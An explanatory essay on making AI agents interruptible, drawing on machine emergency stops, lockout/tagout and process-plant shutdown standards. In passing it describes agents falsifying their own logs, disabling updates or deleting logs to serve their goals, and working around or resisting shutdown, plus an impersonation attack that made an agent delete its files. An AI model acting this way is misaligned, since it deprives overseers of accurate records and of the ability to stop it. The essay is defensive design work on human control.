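# How to stop an AI system that controls its own logs, updates and recovery

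## What has to happen for a system to stop and stay stopped

An emergency shutdown system, or kill switch, lets people quickly halt a process they believe is doing harm. Refineries and chemical plants rely on such systems, and *AI Kill Switches* (Ji, Feldgoise, Miller and colleagues, 2026) describes how lawmakers now want something similar for AI. Researchers call this property interruptibility, which *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) defines in two parts: people can pause, redirect, stop and reverse an AI agent's actions at any point, and the agent cannot tamper with the means of doing so. An agent is an AI model together with the program that carries out its outputs as actions. Tampering becomes difficult to rule out once a company puts the agent in charge of the computers that the stop depends on.

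Suppose a company that sells train tickets online has an AI agent run its service. The agent answers customers, pays refunds and keeps the site up. It also writes the logs that record what happened, installs software updates and restarts whatever fails. One evening it starts refunding tickets that nobody returned, and the engineer on duty wants to stop it. She learns of the refunds, if at all, from logs the agent writes. She sends the stop command to software the agent updated last week. The status page then shows "stopped" because the agent wrote that in its log. Four minutes later the recovery routine, working as the company intended, finds that the service isn't running and restarts it.

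Nothing in this story requires a malicious machine. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which the directorate wrote with five partner agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, contains most of its parts. One agent in the guidance has the goal of maximising uptime and might disable security updates, since updates mean reboots. Another installs patches and has write access across the file system. When somebody asks it to apply a patch and clean up the firewall logs while it is there, it deletes the logs, because its permissions allow it. These are invented scenarios, but the jobs are ordinary ones, and the ticket company has merely given all of them to the same agent. (The agencies advise using agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks.)

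### What it is that acts

A model only produces output, and a program turns that output into an action. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) gives the example of a model that "sends" an email. The model only emits a request, and the email goes out only if the program that holds the email account sends it. Similarly, the ticket company's model can write "refund this customer" any number of times, but no money moves until a program with the right credential (a password or digital key for the payment account) executes the request. Even output in which a model refuses to shut down has no effect until a program carries it out.

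An agent's program is conventional software, so conventional measures work on it, such as revoking its credential, closing its account or cutting its connection. Hall's *What even is an AI kill switch?* quotes Michael Vermeer of the RAND Corporation, who thinks a local cutoff, where "you literally unplug a cable," is probably trivial to build.

The difficulty is knowing where to halt a running agent. Perez counts at least six places, and a halt at any one of them is partial. If the model provider stops the model, instructions already issued may still go through. If the company cuts the agent's access to one tool, the agent may retry or find another route. If the cloud operator shuts down the agent's server, the agent can start again on another. Somebody could also shut down the model's own servers, the chips or the power supply, but cutting the power may corrupt the logs that would explain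 what went wrong. None of these steps recovers a refund that has already left the account. The ticket company's best first move is probably to revoke the payment credential, which it controls itself, provided that the agent cannot issue itself a new one.

### Five steps

A stop that lasts has five steps:

1. Notice: someone learns that there is a reason to stop.
2. Command: someone with the authority to do so gives the order.
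3. Effect: the order takes away the system's ability to act.
4. Confirmation: someone outside the system checks that it has halted.
5. No restart: nothing brings the system back until a person decides that it may run.

Much of the discussion of kill switches concerns only their effect. Ji and colleagues suggest that officials who order a shutdown also ask where the incident comes from, which intervention would halt it with the least disruption, who controls that intervention, and how anyone will verify it. These are good questions, but none of them covers restarting.

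Detection and intervention together must take less time than the system needs to do something that matters for safety, according to *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026). If the agent can pay a thousand refunds a minute and the engineer looks at the logs once an hour, she will stop it too late, even if every part of the stopping process works.

Even when people know about a danger, they don't reliably order a stop. Pilots must break off an unstable landing approach and go around, but according to a figure Perez cites, they do so in only about 3% of cases. The order also has to come from the right person, because attackers can exploit a stop command that anyone can imitate. In one documented case, an agent shut itself down, deleted its files and handed over its administrator rights because a stranger who had changed his display name to match the owner's told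 it to.

There is some evidence about which step tends to be missing. Perez had two language models code about 1,400 recorded incidents of harm from AI, kept 1,213, and found no stop in roughly 80% of them. Where a stop was possible but absent in cases of informational, economic and societal harm, the reason was mostly that nobody clearly had the authority to order it. With agentic systems and physical harm, the reason was mostly a lack of technical capacity, so an order would have had no effect. The percentage is rough because incident databases are patchy and the coding was automated, but the distinction between authority and capacity is still useful. The ticket company's engineer has the authority to stop the system, so any gap in her case is technical.

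A shutdown must also cover what the agent has started. Lu (2026), in *Safe AI Evaluation*, points out that an agent may already have delegated work to other agents, scheduled tasks for later or launched programs that run without it. Stopping the agent can even trigger a program set to start when the agent's regular signal ceases, so whoever stops the agent must disable that program first. Lu proposes keeping a register of everything each agent has started, which the agents cannot alter. A shutdown controller uses the register to cancel tasks, disable schedules and revoke access. The proposal is meant for test environments, where evaluators can build the register from the outset; a company with a live service would have to add one. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) offers two simpler measures. A lead agent signals its sub-agents to shut down when it does, and every agent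 has a time limit, so that one left without a lead still stops. The time limit seems more reliable, since it works even if the lead agent never sends the signal.

Confirming that a system has stopped is easier than one might expect because, as Lu notes, checking whether a process is still running does not require understanding what it was trying to do. The check does need evidence from outside the system. Lu proposes an independent verifier that examines, for instance, a record of network traffic that neither the agent nor the control under test can change. The ticket company could ask its bank whether refunds are still going out.

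### What the agent's other jobs do to the steps

An agent that controls its own logs can make it harder for people to notice that it should be stopped and to confirm that it has stopped. The ticket company's agent could leave the refunds out of the log, so that no one has a reason to stop it, or record a false clean shutdown, so that no one has a reason to check again. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend keeping agents in environments without write access to logs, holding any request to delete log entries until a human approves it, and running several independent monitors that compare the agent's reports with the system's records. To follow this advice, the ticket company would have to remove the agent's ability to write to the log.

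An update can disable the stop button even if the agent making it has no access to the button. Changing a component that the stop software loads is enough, and this can happen by accident in a reasonable update. The failure may go unnoticed until an engineer needs the button, so last year's test is weak evidence that the button still works. Lu wants the verifier to recheck a control whenever a change in its surroundings could affect it. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* adds a rule that if a system has drifted into a state where nobody can safely shut it down or roll it back, that ability must be restored before the system continues with anything that affects safety.

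A recovery routine that is working properly will restart a process that an engineer killed, because the process looks the same as one that crashed. Somebody has to record that the stop was deliberate, in a place that the recovery routine reads and the agent cannot change.

The right to install updates is the broadest of these powers, because whoever can replace software can also replace the program that writes the logs and the rules that govern restarts. If the ticket company takes only one job away from its agent, that job should be installing updates.

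### Terms from safety engineering

For engineers who build shutdown systems for machines, the stop path is everything between the decision to stop and the moment the system can no longer act. It consists of the trigger, the signal, the logic that interprets the signal, and the device that cuts power or access. At the ticket company, it runs from the engineer's keyboard through the network and the stop software to the service that withdraws the payment credential.

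A safe state is the condition, defined in advance, in which a stopped system does no further harm. Reaching it sometimes means leaving parts of the system running. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) sets out a stop protocol for AI systems that blocks the dangerous action at once but lets the definition of a safe state vary by sector. Its incident records give separate times for the block and for reaching the safe state. The ticket company's safe state is probably a site that displays tickets but pays out no money, because switching off the whole site would leave passengers at the barrier unable to show their tickets.

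A fail-safe system goes into its safe state when it loses power or signal. Fail-closed software applies the same idea by refusing an action when it cannot check whether it has permission. Mark Nitzberg of the University of California, Berkeley, gives Hall the example of a system that operates only if it receives a message from the authorities every minute. Blocking that message stops the system, whereas blocking an ordinary stop signal keeps it running. To defeat Nitzberg's arrangement, someone would have to forge the message. The check has to be repeated, though. The Australian Signals Directorate warns about systems that check permissions once, at start-up, and then keep acting on an "allow" that is out of date. A fail-closed service also goes down whenever the permission server does, so a company that cares about uptime, and an agent it scores on uptime, both have a reason to loosen the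 rule.

Manual reset means that a stopped system may run again only after a deliberate human act. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* says the incident record should include both the human review and the approval to restart. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* calls for more before restarting a system that has outpaced its overseers and caused losses: an audit of everything the system did in that period, repair of the harm, and a change of design.

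### What a stop has to withstand

Stops fail for different reasons, and a guarantee against one may give little protection against another. The ILO Encyclopaedia, the International Labour Organization's reference work on safety at work, distinguishes random hardware failures, caused by wear and tear for example, from systematic faults, caused by errors in specification or design. A relay that wears out is a random failure. If the software for stopping the system ignores commands longer than 64 characters, that is a systematic fault, and it has been in every copy since the first day.

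Engineers can estimate how often random breakdowns occur and fit a spare. These measures do little against a design mistake, because the spare has the same mistake and the published failure rates don't count it. Rajaram (2020), writing for the chipmaker Texas Instruments, explains that the calculated rates for random hardware failures exclude systematic failures, such as those caused by design mistakes, which safety standards have manufacturers manage through rigorous development. A stop mechanism can therefore have an excellent failure rate even if it has never been able to work in the situation at hand.

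AI agents fit this scheme badly even when they aren't resisting anything. *Operational Hallucination and Safety Drift in AI Agents* (2026) argues that their failures come from reasoning that goes astray, rather than from hardware faults or explicit logic errors, and calls it an open question how to adapt established safety concepts. It identifies the Simplex architecture as promising, in which a simple, verified controller can override a complex, unverified one. The guarantee doesn't require understanding the complex controller, but it does require that the complex controller be unable to rewrite the simple one, and an agent that installs the updates can rewrite it.

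A system may also act against its own stop. Perez contrasts a train, which resists stopping only through momentum, with a capable agent, which can model the mechanism meant to halt it and work around it. AI models have done this in controlled tests, and the problem appeared outside the laboratory in the incidents of 2026. A stop's failure rate is of little use here because it measures how often the stop breaks down when nothing is trying to break it. A system that opposes the stop can cause a fault just when someone needs it to work, and can do the same to the backup.

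Independence helps when a system opposes being stopped. A stop path is independent if it shares no part, program, credential or operator with the system it stops. In lecture slides on reliability from the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, Rausand sets a strict test: layers of protection count as independent only if someone can demonstrate that no common-cause failure is possible. A common-cause failure is a single fault or change that disables several supposedly separate protections at once. Whoever claims independence has to prove it. At the ticket company, one administrator password gives access to the alarm, the stop command, the status page and the lock on restarts. The agent has that password because it needs it to install updates, so the company can't count these as four independent protections.

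## The emergency stop on a machine

At the ticket company, one password gives access to every part of the stop. The emergency stop on a conveyor belt in a parcel depot is better protected. One human action starts an emergency stop, which overrides every other function of the machine. On the conveyor belt, it is a circuit of switches and wires outside the program that runs the belt, so the program can't close a switch that a person has opened. Most of the parts in this circuit are there in case another part fails.

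### From the button to the motor

Suppose a machine's rollers catch a worker's sleeve and a colleague hits the red button. The button latches, so it stays in until someone twists or pulls it out. The EU's Machinery Directive forbids a button that can latch without giving the stop command, since people could then mistake a running machine for a stopped one. Some small drilling machines instead have a hinged flap with a red knob, and hitting the knob presses the ordinary stop button underneath. The European Commission's *Emergency Stop Devices (MD Annex I 1.2.4.3)* (2014) rejects this design because a user can leave the flap open, and then the machine has no emergency stop.

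The belt can run only while current flows through two contacts behind the button. Pressing the button interrupts the current. A cut wire or a loose plug also interrupts it, which makes the circuit fail-safe. The contacts should also have direct opening action, which means that the stem of the button pushes them apart instead of releasing a spring to do so. If the contacts have stuck together, the force of the hand breaks them loose.

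Each contact has its own circuit, or channel, and both channels lead to a safety relay, a device that keeps its outputs on only while current arrives through both. If one channel opens and the other doesn't, the relay stops the belt and will not reset. A short circuit between the two sets of wires could still carry current past an open contact, so the system also needs a way to detect short circuits. Phoenix Contact, a manufacturer whose safety controllers do the relay's job in software, tells engineers that its emergency stop function doesn't include this check and that they must add it.

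The safety relay can't carry the motor's current, so it operates two contactors, which are heavy electrical switches placed one after the other in the motor's supply. An electromagnet holds each contactor closed, and a spring opens it when the relay cuts the electromagnet's current. A surge can weld one contactor shut. The other would still stop the belt, so nobody would notice that the backup had failed. Each contactor therefore has a small feedback contact, which a rigid link prevents from closing while a main contact is stuck. The relay allows a restart only if both feedback contacts are closed, so after a weld the belt stays off until someone replaces the contactor.

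The confirmation therefore comes from the switches that cut the power, not from the belt's own program. The weld is also discovered at the next restart, when the depot loses some working time, rather than at the next accident. The European Commission's 2024 guide to the Machinery Directive gives the general rule that if a machine can keep running despite a fault because it has a spare, something must detect the fault.

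Many newer machines stop the motor with a function called safe torque off instead of opening a contactor. An electronic drive switches transistors on and off thousands of times a second to produce the alternating current that turns the motor. Safe torque off blocks the signals that control this switching. The drive stays connected to the mains but can't turn the motor, and a single faulty transistor can't reproduce the switching pattern. The motor coasts to a halt, and a hanging load will fall unless a brake holds it.

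Safe torque off is now common enough that IEC (2016), the current basis of the international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, includes requirements for it. However, it puts the cut-off inside the same box as the drive's software. In a simple design the blocking circuit is pure hardware that the software can't override, but a buyer has to check this, which isn't necessary with a contactor because it contains no software.

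### What the standards require

*Safety of machinery* (ISO 13850, 2015) sets out what an emergency stop must do, whatever the machine's power source. A single human action must trigger the stop. It must be available at all times and take priority over all other functions in every operating mode, without interfering with other protection, such as fire suppression or the release of trapped people. Once someone has pressed the button, no start command may take effect until a person resets it. The reset must not start the machine, which needs a separate start command.

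A less obvious requirement is that nobody should have to think about the consequences before pressing. The designer does that thinking beforehand. If cutting all power would make a magnetic clamp drop a piece of steel, the designer keeps the clamp powered. (A chemical plant, where equipment may have to shut down in a set order, needs a different kind of system.)

Under ISO 13850, an emergency stop must also supplement guards and other safeguards, not replace them. The EU Machinery Directive, which a new Machinery Regulation is replacing, has the same rule. A guard keeps a worker's sleeve away from the rollers, whereas the button helps only after the sleeve is caught and somebody presses it.

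In a programmable controller, the ban on automatic restart can depend on a setting. Schneider Electric's *Implementation of safety requirements from applicable standards* tells engineers they can either allow an automatic restart when someone releases the button or use a restart inhibit to prevent it. There can be good reasons to allow it, for example if another part of the circuit already prevents a restart. But anyone with permission to change the program can also change the setting.

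The electrical standard, IEC 60204-1, distinguishes three ways of stopping, which Schneider Electric's *What are the 3 stop categories according to EN60204-1?* sums up in a line each:

- Category 0 cuts the power to the motor immediately.
- Category 1 keeps the power on while the machine comes to a controlled stop, then cuts it.
- Category 2 brings the machine to a controlled stop and leaves the power on.

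An emergency stop may use category 0 or 1. According to JVL's *Emergency stop considerations*, a passage in a motor manual, the choice depends on a risk assessment of the machine. Category 1 suits a heavy saw blade, which might spin for a long time if the motor had no power to brake it. An emergency stop may not use category 2, because only the control system then keeps the machine still. The Commission's guide allows category 2 stops in everyday operation, to make restarting quicker, but warns that a fault in the control system could start the machine, so something must monitor the standstill.

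A timer keeps category 1 from having the same weakness, even though the control system does the braking. SEW-EURODRIVE's *Notes on the stop categories according to EN 60204-1* equates category 1 with a timed safe stop, in which safe torque off follows after a fixed delay, whether or not the braking has worked. This would suit an AI agent well. The ticket company could give its agent thirty seconds to finish a payment and close its files before a timer that the agent can't reach revokes its credential.

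### Stopping a machine and locking it

A latched button keeps the belt still only until somebody twists it to release it. That isn't enough for a mechanic with his arms between the rollers, because his colleagues may not know he is there. ISO 13850 notes that an emergency stop doesn't count as a measure against unexpected start-up.

In the United States, a separate Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) rule covers the servicing of machines. *The control of hazardous energy (lockout/tagout)*, 29 CFR 1910.147, requires workers to physically block a machine's energy with a mechanical device, such as a circuit breaker, a disconnect switch or a valve, before they service it. The rule excludes push buttons and selector switches. A button only sends a signal to other components to cut the power, and those components can fail. *LOTO 4.0*, an article by the compliance consultancy 3E,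 traces the exclusion to a belief in the 1980s that control systems could fail or switch on unexpectedly.

The mechanic first shuts the belt down normally, then opens the disconnect switch and fixes a padlock to it that identifies him. Next he makes any stored energy safe, such as a tensioned spring or compressed air, and checks that the power is off before he touches the rollers. Normally, only the worker who put a lock on may remove it. Some older switches can't take a padlock. For these the rule allows a warning tag, but it requires employers to teach workers that tags "may evoke a false sense of security." Someone who doesn't use the procedure must inspect it at least once a year.

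When OSHA (1989) issued the rule, it expected to prevent about 122 deaths and 28,400 lost-workday injuries a year from machines that came back on after being turned off or that released stored energy.

Stopping a machine and preventing its restart are thus separate duties, with different equipment and often different people. The ticket company's engineer can kill the agent's process, but she has no equivalent of a padlock to keep the recovery routine from restarting it.

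The American rule may be about to change. OSHA (2019) still described control circuits as "not a compliant method" of controlling energy during servicing, in a notice that discussed newer technology. In its July 2026 agenda, the government announced a proposed rule by November, which would probably include computer-based controls, according to Safety+Health's *Trump administration issues latest regulatory agenda* (2026). The case for the change is that safety controllers have improved much since 1989, and that walking to a distant switch for every small job tempts people to skip the lock. The case against it, at least for machines that an AI system maintains, is that a padlock, unlike a safety controller, can't be reprogrammed.

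### How often a stop may fail

A designer also has to show that the stop is reliable enough. ISO 13849-1, the standard for the safety-related parts of machine controls, rates a circuit by its average number of dangerous failures per hour. A failure is dangerous if it leaves the circuit unable to stop the machine, so a fault that stops the machine unnecessarily doesn't count. The ratings, called performance levels, run from a, the lowest, to e. Level c means between one and three dangerous failures per million hours, level d between 0.1 and one, and level e fewer than 0.1. A machine needs a higher level if it can cause serious injury, if people are often near it, or if they would find it hard to get out of the way.

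A single channel that fails dangerously once in 100 years on average has an 18% chance of failing dangerously within 20 years. Its average rate is 1.1 dangerous failures per million hours, which is level c.

A second, identical channel reduces the risk, but by less than one might hope if nobody checks the two channels. If one fails in the third year and the other in the fifteenth, the belt has only one working channel for the twelve years in between, while everyone believes it has two. The chance that both have failed by the end of the 20 years is about 3%.

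If the circuit tests both channels every day and keeps the belt off until someone repairs any fault it finds, the stop fails only when both channels fail on the same day. Each channel has a 1 in 36,500 chance of failing on any given day, so both fail together about once in 3.6 million years.

Nobody should believe that figure, because it assumes that the failures have nothing to do with each other. Suppose that one in fifty of a channel's dangerous failures disables the other channel too, for instance because a voltage surge damages both. Then the stop fails about once in 5,000 years, and practically all of that risk comes from the common cause. With common causes included, the three circuits compare as follows:

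| Circuit | Chance of losing the stop within 20 years | Dangerous failures per million hours | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| One channel | 18% | 1.1 | c |
| Two channels, never checked | 3.6% | 0.2 | d |
| Two channels, checked daily | 0.4% | 0.02 | e |

This simplified calculation assumes that the daily check never misses a fault. A real assessment also considers the circuit's structure and how its makers developed any software. But the calculation shows that money is better spent on preventing failures that disable every channel at once than on adding a third channel. A third channel would increase the 3.6 million years but not the 5,000 if the same surge destroyed all three.

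### Two channels on one chip

Vehicle makers are moving functions from many separate controllers onto a few powerful computers, and the emergency stop may move with them. Wen and Tan (2026) tried this with the Volvo Group in their master's thesis at Chalmers University of Technology, *An ISO 13849 compatible Emergency Stop System*. Their system, intended for driverless vehicles on closed sites such as ports and mines, puts both channels of the stop on a single chip.

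The chip combines ordinary processors with programmable logic, which is circuitry that engineers can configure. Channel A runs on one of the ordinary processors. Channel B runs on a processor of a different design that Wen and Tan built in the programmable logic, with its own memory and its own version of the code. Each channel reads the button through its own wires and determines independently whether to stop. Every 5 milliseconds, the channels exchange short messages containing their status, a sequence number and a checksum. A channel goes into an error state if it disagrees with the other, or receives no messages from it, for 30 milliseconds. Each channel also tests its own processor and memory, and a watchdog timer restarts it if its program hangs for 50 milliseconds.

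In the tests, pressing the button made both channels signal a stop, with no mismatch between them. Wen and Tan then disconnected one channel's input wires one at a time, and sent commands that made the channel report itself as unhealthy. The other channel detected the fault in all four cases, and again when they swapped the roles. To resume operation, they had to release the button and separately press a reset button, after which the system repeated its start-up checks.

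These results are encouraging, but they don't show that the self-tests would catch a real defect in the processor. The commands for simulating an internal fault switch on the fault flag directly or alter a checksum just before the comparison, so they show only that an alarm leads to the error state. The prototype's outputs also light indicator lamps instead of controlling a machine, and Wen and Tan did not build the final stage that would combine the two decisions and cut the power.

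They claim level d. They estimate that the chip has about 62 dangerous failures per billion hours, or one in 1,834 years, but the standard lets them use a value of at most 100 years. They also estimate that the built-in checks detect 96% of dangerous failures in channel A and 93% in channel B. These percentages are averages of typical values from the standard, and the figure for channel B's logic alone is only 80%.

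The standard scores a design's measures against common-cause failures and requires at least 65 points. Wen and Tan give their design 80, including 25 for protection against electromagnetic interference. They did not test this protection on the prototype but expect the finished vehicle to provide it. Without those 25 points, the design would score 55 and fail the requirement.

How independent the channels remain depends on what goes wrong. If a memory cell flips or one processor crashes, they are about as good as two separate boxes, because the fault stays in one channel and the other detects it. If the shared power supply malfunctions, or an error corrupts both channels in the same way, comparing them is useless, as Wen and Tan acknowledge, because both are wrong and still agree. The two channels therefore don't pass Rausand's strict test of independence.

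Changes to the software are a further problem, which the thesis doesn't examine. On this family of chips, the start-up software on the processor side normally loads the programmable logic as well, so a single update package can replace both channels. The self-tests wouldn't detect this. Each channel calculates a checksum of its program at start-up and later checks the program against it, which catches memory errors while the system is running. If someone replaced the program before start-up, the checksum is calculated from the replacement, so every later check passes. Writing different code for the two channels doesn't protect against this either, because whoever controls the update can rewrite both versions. Two safety relays in separate boxes that contain no software don't have this weakness.

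### Who presses, and who could rewire

An emergency stop depends on someone noticing the danger. The process diagram in an earlier edition of the standard (ISO, 1996) begins with a person becoming aware that a stop is necessary. Perez uses the escalator as the simplest case, where anyone can see the hazard, the button has a label, and nobody needs permission to press it. Even then, people may not press it. In February 2026, a man fell at the bottom of an escalator in a station near Boston, and the steps caught his clothing. Riders walked past for more than twenty minutes without pressing the button, until a transit employee stopped the escalator. The man died ten days later. Bystanders would see far less if an AI agent were paying out false refunds.

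The button must also be within the person's reach. Long conveyors have a rope along their length that anyone can pull, and some machines have a pedal or a bar for people whose hands may be trapped. For mobile robots, the stop signal often has to travel by radio. Negri (2026), in *Runtime Safety Engineering for AI-Driven Autonomous Mobile Robots*, a presentation from Amazon Robotics, describes a scenario in which interference blocks the stop command and the robot keeps driving because it can't detect that a command is missing. A wired button doesn't have this problem, since losing the signal stops the machine. Negri proposes that the robot acknowledge every safety command within 10 milliseconds, and that the command be repeated up to three times if it doesn't. That makes delivery more likely, but a regular permission signal like Nitzberg's would work more like a wired button.

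The last assumption is that the machine can't rewire its own button, which is so obvious for a conveyor belt that it hardly needs stating in the standards. Negri observes that the classical standards expect engineers to specify a machine's behaviour fully at the design stage, list its possible faults, and validate it once. An AI agent that maintains the depot's safety controllers breaks all three expectations. It could change the restart setting to automatic in the same session as it installs a legitimate update, and every contact, relay and contactor would still pass its test.

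## The automatic shutdown system of a process plant

Cutting the power to a chemical reactor can make it more dangerous, because the chemicals inside keep reacting. Refineries and chemical plants therefore have an automatic system that shuts equipment down in a set order. The standards for these systems also cover questions that any company with an AI agent will face, such as who may switch off a protection for maintenance and whether two protections can fail together.

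### Why cutting the power isn't enough

Suppose two liquids react in a vessel and give off heat. Cold water flows through a jacket around the vessel, and a stirrer keeps the hot liquid moving past the cold wall. The mixture reacts faster as it gets hotter, so if the water removes heat too slowly, the temperature rises at an increasing rate until a relief valve opens or the vessel bursts. Cutting the electricity would stop the water pump and the stirrer but not the reaction. HSE's *Control systems*, guidance from Britain's workplace safety regulator, warns that losing a single service, such as cooling or stirring, can start a runaway reaction.

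A shutdown therefore has to turn some things off and keep others on. Here the system might first close the feed valves and leave the water and the stirrer running. If the temperature still rises, it pumps in an inhibitor, a chemical that halts the reaction. The stirrer must keep turning to spread the inhibitor through the vessel. Perez calls this a sequenced shutdown, since the same actions in the wrong order could cause an accident.

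One reactor can safely send its gas to the flare, the tall stack where a plant burns off waste gas, but five reactors doing so at once may overload it. IEC (2003), the first edition of the process industry's standard for shutdown systems, requires designers to identify in advance any states that are safe individually but hazardous together.

A feed valve is easy to make fail-safe. Compressed air holds the valve open against a spring, and a small electric valve keeps the air in. If the current stops, the air escapes and the spring closes the feed valve. An inhibitor pump can't work this way, because it needs power to run. Perez notes that tripping (shutting down automatically) on loss of power is the dominant practice in the industry, but the standard doesn't require it.

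The standard requires designers to specify whether a function trips when it gains power or when it loses power. Equipment that doesn't go to its safe state without power needs a backup supply, such as a battery, and a way to detect power failures and broken circuits. For example, a current too weak to start the inhibitor pump can flow constantly through the wire to it. If the wire breaks, the current stops, which reveals the fault before the pump is needed.

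### From the sensor to the valve

Engineers call the automatic shutdown a safety instrumented system. Sensors measure a quantity such as temperature, a logic unit compares the readings with a limit, and valves or switches shut the process down if the limit is crossed. This system is one of several layers of protection. The ordinary control system regulates the temperature, and if that fails, an alarm gives an operator the chance to correct it. The automatic shutdown comes next, followed by relief valves and physical containment.

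Many plants use three sensors and shut down when two of them show a dangerous reading. One faulty sensor then can't prevent a shutdown or cause a needless one. HSE recommends measuring the danger as directly as possible. A sensor on the stirrer's shaft will show a normal speed even if the blades have fallen off, so it is better to measure the force needed to turn the shaft. A plant should also measure the flow of cooling water instead of checking whether the pump is on. The ticket company would follow the same advice by checking with its bank.

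The valve is often the weakest part. A shutdown valve may stay open for a year and then stick when it has to close. Partly closing it during normal operation reveals some of these faults, though HSE doesn't accept this as a substitute for a full test.

People need a way to shut the plant down themselves. The 2003 standard normally requires a manual control, such as a button, that operates the valves without going through the logic unit. Operators at the Salem nuclear plant had to shut the reactor down manually in 1983, when the automatic system failed. Not everyone is allowed to use the manual control. According to Perez, US federal law assigns emergency shutdowns to "qualified operators." After a fire at Chevron's refinery in Richmond in 2012, California gave every refinery employee the authority to recommend a shutdown and the qualified operator in charge the authority to order one. Leaving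 the decision to qualified operators prevents needless shutdowns, which are risky in a refinery, but it means that a worker who smells gas has to persuade one of them to act.

After a trip, the plant must normally stay in its safe state until someone resets the system. HSE advises against trips that reset themselves unless there is a good justification. After the reactor cools down, the fault that made it overheat may still be there. If the plant restarted as soon as the temperature reading returned to normal, the reactor could overheat repeatedly.

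### What the standards require

The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) publishes the two main standards. IEC 61508 covers electronic safety systems in every industry, and IEC 61511 adapts it to process plants. IEC 61508 is in its second edition (IEC, 2010). Voting on a third edition closed on 13 November 2026, and the 61508 Association expects publication in early 2027 (*Standards Development*).

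The current edition of IEC 61511 is the second (IEC, 2016), with an amendment from 2017. The IEC still listed both in February 2026 (IEC, 2026). The first edition, from 2003, already had detailed rules on who can change or disable a shutdown system. The second, which Europe adopted as *Functional safety* (IEC, 2017), covers design, common-cause failures and the response to faults under the same headings as the first.

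The 2003 text requires plants to keep the ordinary control system separate from the shutdown system, unless they build the control system to the same standard. The two systems may exchange readings. Under a note, safety functions that share equipment with other functions are adequately independent only if neither a failure of the other functions nor "programming access" to their software can cause a dangerous failure of the safety functions. The ticket company fails this test because the password that lets its agent program the website also gives access to the stop software.

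For the same reason, the rules let operators see the shutdown system's status on their screens but not change its program from there. Engineers change it through a separate interface, and the plant may have to disconnect their programming panels during normal operation. Sensors that contain software need write protection against accidental remote changes, unless a safety review allows remote changes.

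A plant may use a general-purpose industrial controller as its logic unit if the controller has a good record. For one of the middle safety levels, the assessment must show, among other things, that "the system does not use artificial intelligence nor dynamic reconfiguration." This rule keeps AI out of the logic unit but doesn't address an AI agent that maintains the unit from outside, which was hardly a practical question in 2003. The general rules on access and changes would have to cover that case.

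The safety integrity level (SIL) states how reliable a shutdown must be. It depends on how much the shutdown has to reduce the risk:

| Level | Probability of failure on demand | Reduces the risk by a factor of |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 | 10 to 100 |
| SIL 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 | 100 to 1,000 |
| SIL 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 | 1,000 to 10,000 |
| SIL 4 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 | 10,000 to 100,000 |

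Plants can credit an ordinary control system that doesn't meet the standard with reducing risk only by a factor of less than 10, however well it has worked so far. Under the standard, plants should avoid SIL 4, the highest level, where they reasonably can, because such reliability is hard to reach and harder to maintain. If the analysis calls for SIL 4, they should consider making the process itself less dangerous or adding other layers of protection.

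A shutdown system may sit idle for years, so a fault can remain hidden until an emergency. Operators run periodic proof tests to find such faults. These tests must cover the whole system, from the sensor through the logic unit to the valve. HSE wants plants to test under the conditions expected in a real trip, as far as this is safe. For example, a valve that closes easily in an empty pipe may not close against full pressure.

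Testing a sensor on a running plant usually means bypassing it, so that the test doesn't trip the plant. The 2003 text requires a key or password for bypass switches, and operators must know when a bypass is active. A bypass should also leave the alarms and the manual shutdown working. Somebody must reset every bypass to its normal position before the hazards return, for instance when the plant starts up after work on the shutdown system.

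Changes to the shutdown system must be authorised before work starts, and their possible effects on safety must be analysed. The plant must keep records of the approvals and of tests showing that the change hasn't damaged parts it wasn't meant to affect. Any change to the logic requires a new full proof test, unless a review finds that a partial one is enough. Changes to the ordinary control system should also be reviewed, since they may make emergencies more frequent. An AI agent that installs updates every day would make full testing impractical, so a company would have to exempt most updates from these rules or take the clearly safer option of keeping the stop software out of the agent's reach.

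### Alarms at La Porte

In November 2014, four workers died at DuPont's insecticide plant in La Porte, Texas. The accident began with a forgotten bypass, according to the US Chemical Safety Board's report, *Toxic Chemical Release at the DuPont La Porte Chemical Facility* (2019). That spring, workers had needed water to clean a tank, but an automatic interlock would have closed the water valve. They connected the valve directly to the air supply, which forced it to stay open. Nobody removed the connection afterwards, and the company's procedures didn't require anyone to check for it before the plant restarted.

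In November, water flowed through that valve into a raw material, and the unit had to shut down. During the shutdown, water also got into a pipe containing methyl mercaptan, a highly toxic chemical, and in the cold weather the two formed an ice-like plug. Workers poured hot water on the pipe to melt the plug and opened valves to a waste gas pipe to give the chemical room to expand. When the plug cleared early on 15 November, liquid methyl mercaptan ran into the waste gas pipe.

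At 2:51 a.m., alarms in the control room showed high pressure. Water often collected in the waste gas pipe and caused such alarms, and workers usually drained it by hand. The shift supervisor and an operator went to the building separately, probably to drain the pipe. Some time after 3 a.m., one of them, most likely the supervisor, opened the drain valves. The liquid that came out was methyl mercaptan, which killed them both.

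Three gas detectors in the building set off alarms in the control room between 3:24 and 3:26. The operator at the control board was concentrating on the pressure. He acknowledged the alarms but didn't remember them afterwards. When a colleague in the building called for help over the radio, others ran in without breathing equipment, and one of them died. His brother followed with emergency respirators and died trying to save him.

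Control room staff took about 40 minutes to realise how serious the release was. The pump that fed it ran until 6:02, and nobody used the storage tank's emergency valve until 10:07, seven hours after the release began. By then about 24,000 pounds (11 tonnes) of methyl mercaptan had escaped.

The detectors worked, but people had learned to ignore the alarms. The attempts to clear the pipe had set off 32 gas alarms in the previous 17 hours. Methyl mercaptan smells of rotten cabbage at a few parts per billion, far below a harmful dose, so workers smelled it every day and felt fine. The alarms went off only at 25 parts per million, although the legal limit for exposure was 10. The detectors' range also ended at 25, so the control room couldn't have told from the reading whether the concentration was just above that or many times higher. The building had no automatic lights or sirens to warn the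 people about to go in.

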